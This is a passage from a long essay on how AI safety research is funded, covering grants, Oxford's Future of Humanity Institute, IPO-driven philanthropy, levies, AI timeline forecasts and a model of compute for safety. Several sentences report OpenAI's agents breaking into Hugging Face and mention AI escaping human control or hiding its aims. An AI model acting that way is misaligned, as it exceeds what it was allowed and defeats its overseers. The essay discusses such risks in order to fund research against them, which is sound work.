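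That is enough money for many seven-year programmes, but few of the grants appear to last that long. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, the new nonprofit for alignment theory. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, which studies how to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory. LawZero, founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build AI that judges whether claims are true without pursuing goals of its own.

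Governments also fund some programmes. ARIA, a British public agency that uses many of DARPA's methods, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay within set limits. Government money supports TRAILS, a group of American universities that study trustworthy AI.

| Programme | Main funder | Amount | Term | What further money depends on | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
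| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus $52 million | Not announced | Hiring and compute needs, for the $52 million | 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million | Two years | Not announced | 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68 million | Three years | Not announced | 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Five main supporters | Over $30 million | Not announced | Not announced | 2025 |
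| LawZero | Several philanthropists | About $30 million | About 18 months | New fundraising | 2025 |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | £27 million | Not announced | New application rounds | 2025 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Usually three to five years | ARIA's decision | 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian government | C$50 million | Five years | A new government budget | 2024 |
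| TRAILS | Two US government agencies | $20 million | Five years | A new application | 2023 |

Only two of the nine, Canada's institute and TRAILS, have a fixed term of five years, and none has a longer one. These two are also among the smallest. Canada's institute has the equivalent of about US$7 million a year and TRAILS has $4 million a year, compared with about $35 million a year for Redwood. If Resolution spent at Redwood's rate, its full $160 million would last about four and a half years, and the guaranteed part about three.

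Short terms matter less if funders usually renew them. Epoch AI's new grant follows four years of support from the same funder, so it will have had seven years of support by the time the grant ends. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, less than a year before the larger commitment. But a researcher deciding in year one whether to start a seven-year project has to guess whether the funder will keep renewing.

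Coefficient Giving has reduced the risk of a gap between grants by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution got its grant in six weeks. Fast decisions help a team whose money is about to run out, but they don't commit the funder to renewing a grant.

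The Alignment Project's grants are much smaller, typically between £50,000 and £1 million. If the 60 projects shared the whole fund equally, each would get £450,000. That could pay for two researchers for two years, at a full cost of about £112,000 each a year. This is enough to test an idea, but not to develop a series of results into a method that developers can use.

### What independent researchers lack

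Companies have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and large amounts of compute, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes this division of labour and says outside work would be especially valuable if today's main methods stopped working as models grew. The argument suits a company that wants to keep its models to itself, but Resolution has made a similar choice, and will buy compute for small and medium-sized experiments but won't do any large training runs.

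Pay is harder to match. Resolution promises well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but admits that it can't compete with shares in a leading AI company. Governments have the same problem. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that public AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Losing people is particularly damaging in serial work, because someone who leaves in year four takes much of what the team learned in the first three.

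Access to models depends on the companies' consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, the groups can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the people who built them. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training.

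Outsiders have rarely had such close access, and it could reveal problems that nobody can find by testing a finished product. But OpenAI agreed to it under pressure, after its agents' break-ins, and the agreements support its commitments under a White House accord that no court can enforce. OpenAI called this a first phase and said that longer engagements would follow. A team planning a seven-year study would need to know that it would keep its access to the models throughout, whatever it published along the way.

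Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models, which anyone can download. Hugging Face used open models to reproduce part of Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens. But the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest systems.

### What universities offer

Universities already employ people for decades. A professor with tenure can work on a question for ten years without a funder's permission, although tenure doesn't pay for compute or assistants. Doctoral training lasts three or four years in Britain and often five or six in America, which is longer than several of the grants in the table. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, has offered doctoral students in AI safety five years of funding. Such fellowships are one of the simplest ways to fund long research, and they also train people whom later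 programmes will need.

Academics can usually publish results that embarrass a company, and no product manager can move them to another project. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that this independence is now universities' main strength. Chesterman and Loy argue that AI research has moved to private laboratories with more data, compute and engineers, which makes it harder for academics to reproduce or challenge the results. They advise universities to stop competing with those laboratories and concentrate on judging and checking knowledge.

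That advice seems too modest for alignment theory, which depends more on good ideas than on the largest models. The Alignment Project is paying economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and information affect an AI system's behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose outcomes, according to UK AISI, follow a known probability distribution. Developers could then better predict what kind of model they would get. The researchers still have to test the method on models of a meaningful size.

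### How Oxford lost the Future of Humanity Institute

A university can also end a programme that donors want to fund. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted 19 years, according to its closing statement. It was one of the first academic groups to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Jan Leike worked there early in his career and later became a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Researchers had no teaching duties and, over time, less pressure to publish in ordinary journals.

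In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes a philanthropic offer to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, which the university found too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers. Getting one small grant into the institute's account had taken 308 emails. By June 2022 FHI's staff was back to its 2017 size. The institute lost senior researchers and a promising group of junior ones because of the freeze, according to its final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

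Former staff blame the faculty, but some also blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom in a letter for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that he wasn't a racist. According to Bostrom, the university later told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure and that it couldn't manage the institute any more. Oxford's public statement gave no specific reason.

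A ten-year grant wouldn't have kept FHI open, because the faculty could still have refused to let it hire anyone. According to The Decoder, FHI's final report concluded that the institute should perhaps have invested more in university politics and relationships. Donors had little influence over the university. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

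A funder would have more bargaining power before it paid, so it could ask the university at that point to agree in writing on who can hire staff and accept gifts, and on whether the institute can leave with its money and people. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, became independent and has outlasted it.

### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

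Much of the new money that safety researchers hope for will come from AI company shareholders. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. She assumed donors would give away 10% of that each year, which would add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger rounded this to $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The estimate covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare, so safety research would get only part of the money.

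Anthropic has since listed, though OpenAI hasn't. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A month before the listing, Rao (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company itself had pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. That pledge would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

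The money may take years to reach researchers. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the charities later. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warns that the money may never reach charities, since these accounts have no deadline for paying it out, and that more than $300 billion of philanthropic money is already in the system.

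Share prices can also fall in the middle of a programme. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion, and the donors behind a team in the third year of a seven-year programme could be much poorer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Redwood, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient Giving, which expects to grow with the new AI fortunes.

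This connection could be useful, because if AI companies do well, the risks will probably grow faster and donors will have more money to reduce them. If the companies do badly, development may slow and the research may become less urgent. Some philanthropists choose investments for this reason, a strategy called mission hedging. Mission hedging makes sense for a donor deciding how much to spend in total, but a theorist in the third year of a programme still needs a salary when the companies do badly. A funder can solve this by selling enough shares to cover the whole programme when it promises the money, and keeping the proceeds in safer investments.

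Donors with AI shares may also be reluctant to fund research that could lower the value of those shares, such as a study that persuades governments to restrict the largest models. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. The nonprofit will still have less to give away if Anthropic's value falls. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Redwood's investigation is consistent with that, but Redwood was investigating Anthropic's main rival. An equally public investigation of Anthropic by a Coefficient Giving grantee would be a harder test of the funder's independence.

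The field also depends heavily on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Resolution has no other funder yet. Tuna wrote for Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that she and her husband are approaching a rate of giving that will eventually use up their fortune. They could change their minds about AI before then, and no other donor currently seems ready to replace $1 billion a year.

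### Gifts from the companies themselves

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in early 2026. This was about a fifth of the fund, and roughly as much cash as OpenAI expected to use up every hour and a half that year. The project's other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

The companies don't choose the projects; AISI's expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. OpenAI said its money paid for proposals that had already passed expert review and didn't influence the selection. This is a good safeguard for the first round but a weaker one for later rounds, because researchers who want another grant in two years know which companies help pay for it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the members of the fund's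 advisory board, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent critic of the way companies are building AI, and Zico Kolter, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. A fund that supports research on AI companies could easily exclude their directors from its advisory board, though none of this is evidence that OpenAI has influenced a decision.

The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and that it expected to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". The four resilience areas are the safety of AI models, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI announced that the Foundation's plans include independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on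 preventing safety problems.

The plan has no yearly schedule or fixed amount for model safety. The Foundation is less independent of OpenAI than the Alignment Project is. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its resilience work, co-founded OpenAI, and the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. If one of its researchers found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, publishing it could reduce the money for every other grant. The Foundation could pay outside reviewers to choose the projects. It could also promise in each contract that researchers can publish without its approval.

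### Public money and elections

Public funding doesn't depend directly on AI share prices, but governments also change their plans. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's new government shelved its predecessor's promises of £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for other AI computing. The following June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Although the revived project was almost the same, a research team that needed the computer would have lost ten months of planning.

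The US government created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a budget of about $10 million. In June 2025 a new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. The White House also proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which helps fund TRAILS, by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but the NSF had already cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025, many of them mid-term, so a five-year award from the US government may not run its full term.

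Legislators can offer some protection. The law that created ARIA in 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. But the law doesn't guarantee ARIA's budget or protect any one programme, so ARIA could end Safeguarded AI at any time.

A programme would probably be safer with both public and philanthropic money, since an election and a fall in AI shares are unlikely to have the same cause. Combining funders helps only if they don't all face the same risk. Suppose a programme has five equal funders and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five withdraw that year is about 0.03%. If all five hold their wealth in AI shares and would withdraw for the same reason, it is close to 20%. FAR.AI has more funders than Resolution, but one of its five main supporters is Coefficient Giving and another is a fund connected to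 the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, so it has less protection than five independent funders would give it.

### What would it cost to guarantee the money?

The most secure arrangement is an endowment, a sum that a programme invests so that it can live off the returns. The size needed is the yearly budget divided by the share of the endowment that the programme spends each year. A team that wants $20 million a year for ever, and spends 4% a year, needs

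$20 million / 0.04 = $500 million

This works if the investments earn about 4% a year more than inflation, so that the endowment keeps its value. It also requires sensible investments. If the whole sum were in AI shares and they halved, $20 million would be 8% of what was left, and the team would have to cut its budget or slowly use up the endowment.

Few research programmes need to last for ever. To pay $20 million a year for only ten years, at the same rate of return, a donor needs

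$20 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 ≈ $162 million

A donor could guarantee three separate ten-year programmes for the price of one permanent institute. The $162 million is almost exactly what Coefficient Giving promised to Resolution. Resolution plans to grow quickly instead of spreading the money over ten years, partly because it expects AI to do much of the research soon.

A serious disadvantage of an endowment is that once the trustees have the money, nobody outside can easily stop a programme that has become useless, and the founders' idea of an important question may be out of date in fifteen years. A staged grant is paid in parts, so the donor can stop it, but its effect on research depends on the conditions for each payment. Resolution's extra $52 million depends on whether it can hire good people and needs more compute, not on whether it proves a theorem by a certain date, so its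 researchers have little reason to choose an easy problem. A donor could combine an endowment's security with a staged grant's flexibility by putting the whole sum in a trust that releases the later years' money only after a review.

### Levies and an international laboratory

Governments could also make AI companies pay for research without letting them choose what the money funds. Britain already does this with gambling. Gambling companies used to decide how much to give for research and treatment, and some researchers refused the money because they thought it compromised them. Since April 2025, the companies have instead had to pay a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of their gambling income. The government expects to raise about £100 million a year, a fifth of which goes to research through a public funding agency.

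A 0.1% levy on AI companies' revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would fund three programmes costing $20 million a year each. The cost to Anthropic would be very small. The levy would also directly address the appropriability problem, because rivals would pay at the same rate and no company would be at a competitive disadvantage for contributing.

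Income from a levy still rises and falls with the industry. It would shrink if governments restricted AI, which might make officials reluctant to impose restrictions. Politicians may also fail to spend the money. From 1983 to 2014, American electricity companies paid the government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear power, to finance permanent storage for nuclear waste. The fund contains more than $40 billion, but there is still no permanent store. A levy for long-term research would need a law that sends the money to an independent body automatically, without an annual vote. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at FHI proposed a voluntary alternative in 2020, in which companies would promise to share any enormous future profits, but the money would arrive only after a company had made such profits.

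The most ambitious proposal is an international laboratory, which Lewis Ho and colleagues discussed in a 2023 paper on international institutions for advanced AI. Governments would jointly pay for safety researchers, compute and access to advanced models, much as CERN's members share the cost of its machines. The laboratory's results would be public, and no single government or company could end it. Ho and colleagues also noted that companies might refuse to share their models for security or commercial reasons, and that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could have had more influence on the models people use.

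A collider can also produce useful results for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. The members would have to agree repeatedly to buy new chips, so a treaty would give AI researchers less certainty than it gives physicists. Setting up the laboratory could take a long time. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, eight years after an early public call for a European laboratory. ITER, a shared nuclear fusion project, grew out of a 1985 proposal, but its members didn't sign the final agreement until 2006, and the reactor still isn't running. Researchers who want to start in 2027 will need another source of money for the first several years.

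## Is a ten-year programme worth starting if powerful AI may come sooner?

An eight-year safety programme that starts in January 2027 will produce its main result at the end of 2034. If a company builds an AI system capable of escaping human control in 2030, that result will come more than four years too late. The programme will also have used researchers and money that could have gone to two-year projects, some of which might have finished in time. On this view, short funding cycles do little harm, because the research they discourage would have finished too late anyway.

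Forecasts by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, support this objection. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), quotes Amodei's prediction from early 2025 that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In spring 2025, Amodei also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts are right, companies will probably build such powerful AI before they have a reliable way to diagnose it.

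Another version of the objection is about influence. Before Anthropic's listing, the investor mhdempsey argued in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that people who care about safety had about a year to build it into contracts, certification and liability. After that, public shareholders and competition would leave them with no power over the companies. This is a reason to hurry, but also to place long-term research outside shareholders' control.

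### When might powerful AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The other figures come from Ord's essay.

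| Forecaster | What the AI must do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Patel | Learn any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Ord | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | Do all remote work | 2045 |
| Expert panel | Beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

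The forecast in the last row is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. The median panel member gave that an 80% chance. Taken at face value, this implies an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050.

The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo's test looks at least as hard as the panel's and his median is still 20 years earlier. A system could become dangerous without passing either test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, couldn't do every office job. Some safety research therefore has to be ready well before any of these dates.

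But a median doesn't show how unsure each person is. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for powerful AI to arrive, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then and more than a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. Ord's range is even wider, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He argues that planners should use the whole range instead of picking a side, because informed people disagree so much and most of them are themselves uncertain.

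That is good advice for a funder, but some forecasts are still more credible than others. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants now expects powerful AI sooner than before because of rapid progress, AI systems that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. Forecasts also change a lot. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average expected wait for AI with general human-level abilities fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Anyone who starts a ten-year programme should expect to revise the deadline several times before the programme ends.

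### What is best done early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that research on a distant danger is often wasted because people find it hard to foresee what will be needed. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that companies build another kind, or that ordinary engineers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that an hour of specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as an hour done later.

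Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a field is moving in the wrong direction, changing course now saves more wasted effort than changing course in ten years. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer when they start sooner. An hour spent recruiting people can produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building the field and choosing its direction, and leaving most research on specific dangers until afterwards. When he made this recommendation, experts typically gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

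He made an exception for research whose steps must be done in order. He was less sure of this than of the rest, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of only a couple of years. Learning from human preferences, however, took about five years.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do some specific research early anyway. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes soon, only the people already working on it can help, so each of them matters more. The paper assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

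He compared the danger from AI arriving within 20 years with the danger from AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little more work on the near danger, relative to the distant one, is

(relative probability) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (work the distant problem will get / work the near problem will get)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each part, and their medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work on the near danger was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though these researchers thought AI was much more likely to come late.

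That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows in proportion to the work already done on it. He then compared past work on the two problems, and the medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes extra work on the distant danger about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the nearer one. He thought the truth lay between these results. The estimates came from five to eight colleagues and varied so much that using a different person's numbers could reverse the answer.

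In 2015 "soon" meant before 2035. A ten-year programme that starts in 2027 would end just after that, so these arguments now favour different work than they did then. Field-building still makes sense if AI comes late. AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a subject about ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. But someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, after Kokotajlo's median forecast.

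The difficulty of predicting AI progress is also a reason to choose questions that will outlast today's models. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a method that used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method didn't depend on robots, so it could later be used to train ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't have planned for. A programme tied to the details of one company's current model would be much less likely to be useful in 2034.

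### A three-year programme or an eight-year one?

Suppose a funder can pay for a three-year programme worth 1 if it finishes before powerful AI arrives, or an eight-year programme worth 3. A result that comes too late is worth nothing. If there is a 70% chance that powerful AI is more than three years away, the short programme is worth 0.7 on average. The long one is worth 3p, where p is the chance that powerful AI is more than eight years away. It wins if

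3p > 0.7, or p > 23%

A long programme can be the better choice even when it will probably finish too late. But someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance of having eight years before powerful AI arrives should choose a short one.

This comparison is a little unfair to short programmes, because a team that finishes one in year three can start another. The table below assumes a start in January 2027 and uses rough probabilities that I estimated from Kokotajlo's and Ord's published forecasts.

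| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than three years | 60% | 85% |
| Chance of more than six years | 37% | 70% |
| Chance of more than eight years | 30% | 60% |
| Value of one three-year programme | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Value of two three-year programmes in a row | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Value of one eight-year programme | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Two short programmes in a row narrowly beat the long one on Kokotajlo's dates, but the long one wins on Ord's. The result depends at least as much on the made-up assumption that the long programme is worth 3 short ones. To beat two in a row, it would have to be worth more than 3.2 short ones on Kokotajlo's dates, or 2.6 on Ord's. That seems unlikely for a question that short projects can answer piece by piece. If the question needs a chain of results, two separate short projects may be worth very little, and the long programme could easily exceed either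 threshold.

A long programme is much safer if it produces useful results along the way. Suppose it produces something worth 0.5 in year three, such as a tool that auditors can use, and the remaining 2.5 in year eight. With a 70% chance that powerful AI is more than three years away, the programme is worth 0.35 + 2.5p, so it beats a single short programme if p is above 14%, rather than 23%. On Kokotajlo's dates, its value rises to 1.05, more than that of two short programmes in a row.

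A late result may also keep some value. A study of how AI affects workers would still help governments two years after powerful AI had arrived peacefully, although a method for detecting hidden aims is useless once people have lost control of a system that has them. If late results kept a fifth of their value, the original threshold would fall from 23% to about 7%.

Ord made a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His guess fits the arithmetic, because a person's best option is often worth several times as much as the next one.

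### Could AI do the research faster?

An eight-year programme might finish early if AI systems take over much of the research. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to automate research this way in 2023, and Resolution has a version of that plan now. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation and wants to raise at least ten times its initial funding if it can show that this works.

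Resolution thinks the time is right for two reasons. AI systems have become much better at writing code since late 2025, so they can run experiments largely by themselves. They have also begun to solve hard mathematical problems, and one disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Resolution wants to use AI for both theory and experiments because each can expose mistakes in the other.

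How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. Suppose AI does six of the eight years' work ten times as fast, but the other two years can't be shortened because they involve waiting for people or institutions. The programme would then take 2.6 years. If AI could speed up only four of the eight years, the programme would take 4.4 years.

Mistakes are a bigger worry. A computer can check whether a formal proof follows from its definitions, but not whether the definition of "safe" describes what people want. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Errors also build up in serial work. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Resolution expresses uncertainty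 about whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't trying to mislead anyone.

mhdempsey doubts that companies will use their best models this way. The post discusses plans by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Hubinger wants to use the latest trustworthy models to study alignment before the hardest problems appear. Hobbhahn's minimum plan has companies using their best models overwhelmingly for alignment and security research, and accepting months of delay to releases. A company with public shareholders would find that expensive. Anthropic's own estimate, cited by the economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is that safety work received about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. That is a single week and the labels were approximate, but it is nowhere near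 "overwhelmingly".

Automation can also bring the deadline forward. If AI makes all research three times as fast, an eight-year safety programme takes less than three years, but five years of work on more powerful models takes less than two, so the safety programme still finishes late. Automation helps only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up work on more powerful models, or if companies choose to use it that way.

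The chance that powerful AI may come sooner affects what a long programme should do first. There is little point in a person spending 2027 on routine experiments that an AI system could run in a week in 2029. Researchers can make better use of the early years by choosing the questions, writing good definitions and learning to recognise a wrong answer, since they will need all three to supervise automated work.

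### Would slowing down buy enough time?

Amodei now wants the industry to slow AI development. In a September 2026 essay quoted by Moran, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment.

A delay of a year or two would help short programmes more than long ones. If powerful AI arrived two years later than Kokotajlo expects, the chance that a three-year programme would finish in time would rise from about 60% to almost 90%, but the chance for an eight-year programme would rise only from 30% to 37%. Such a delay could therefore be very valuable for research that is nearly finished or that AI has already shortened, but it wouldn't make a typical ten-year programme likely to finish in time.

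It is also unclear who would slow down. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only weeks, and a company that pauses alone for longer may lose its lead. A slowdown that includes rival countries would require ways to verify it, and those countries may never reach an agreement if funders wait for one before paying for verification research.

Extra time doesn't automatically make anyone safer either. If developers keep using dangerous models while they slow down, there are more months in which something can go wrong. A company could also spend the extra year on products instead of safety.

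### Where would the computing power come from?

Gan examines whether a company that wants more compute for safety research should take chips from serving customers or from the research that makes its models more capable, a question that follows from Amodei's proposal.

His model covers a takeoff period of 18 months, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts. The company's compute doubles every six months. It begins with 50% in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At any moment, the danger of a permanent loss of human control is

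(h + k × pace) × e⁻ˢ

Here h is the danger from each month at the current level of capability, k is the danger from each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger.

Taking chips from customers for safety research worsens their service now, while taking them from capability research slows AI development instead. Slower development gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to dangerous models for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the benefit of the extra learning is more than five times the harm from the extra exposure. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the harm would outweigh the benefit, and taking a chip from customers would reduce the danger more than taking one from capability research.

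Slowing development also makes customers wait longer for compute. When the takeoff period ends, the company no longer needs capability research and could give those chips to customers. Gan caps customers' total loss at 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the period. Under that cap, taking compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the period. Below that threshold, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

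The threshold moves a lot with some assumptions.

- If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, it should contribute whatever customers can use later, because losing a few chips barely slows it.
- If it starts with less than 42%, customers should pay even if they could never use the freed chips.
- If customers can be asked to give up more than about 30% of the value of their service, capability research should contribute in every case, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more.

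Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose prospectus implies that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

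The length of the takeoff period hardly affects who should pay. The threshold is 60.6% for nine months, 63.5% for 18 and 60.9% for 36. A longer period makes each cut to capability research cause a longer delay, but it also makes customers go without their chips for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Takeoff length still matters for researchers, because a team can do far more in 36 months than in nine.

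Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe more when more of it is done early. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8% of compute, all of it taken from customers, lowers the chance to 58%. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and reducing the share over time lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

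Gan assumes that there is no safety knowledge at the start of the takeoff period, but his formula can also be used to estimate the value of earlier research. If a programme completed before then halved the danger at every later moment, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would fall from 75% to 50%. That is slightly better than the best plan that takes chips only from customers, and it would take none from them. But nobody knows which programme, if any, could halve the danger.

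The model offers little guidance on how such a programme would work. In it, safety knowledge grows smoothly with time and compute, with no failed ideas and no results that depend on earlier ones. The dangers are assumed, only one company makes decisions, and its rivals are represented only by a 12-month limit on delay. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. I'd treat the percentages as illustrations, and I think the case for doing safety research early is stronger than the case for any particular threshold.

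Gan also tests a form of ring-fencing, in which a regulator fixes each activity's share of compute before knowing how well safety research works. In most of his cases, fixing the shares early adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk. The increase is much larger when safety research also makes models more capable, up to 5.9 points in his main case. Learning from human preferences had this effect, so the exception may be common.

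### Funding both kinds of research

A funder can plan for more than one possible date. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, and its other AI teams work on subjects that could matter under several timelines. Its head of AI safety grants thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI comes late.

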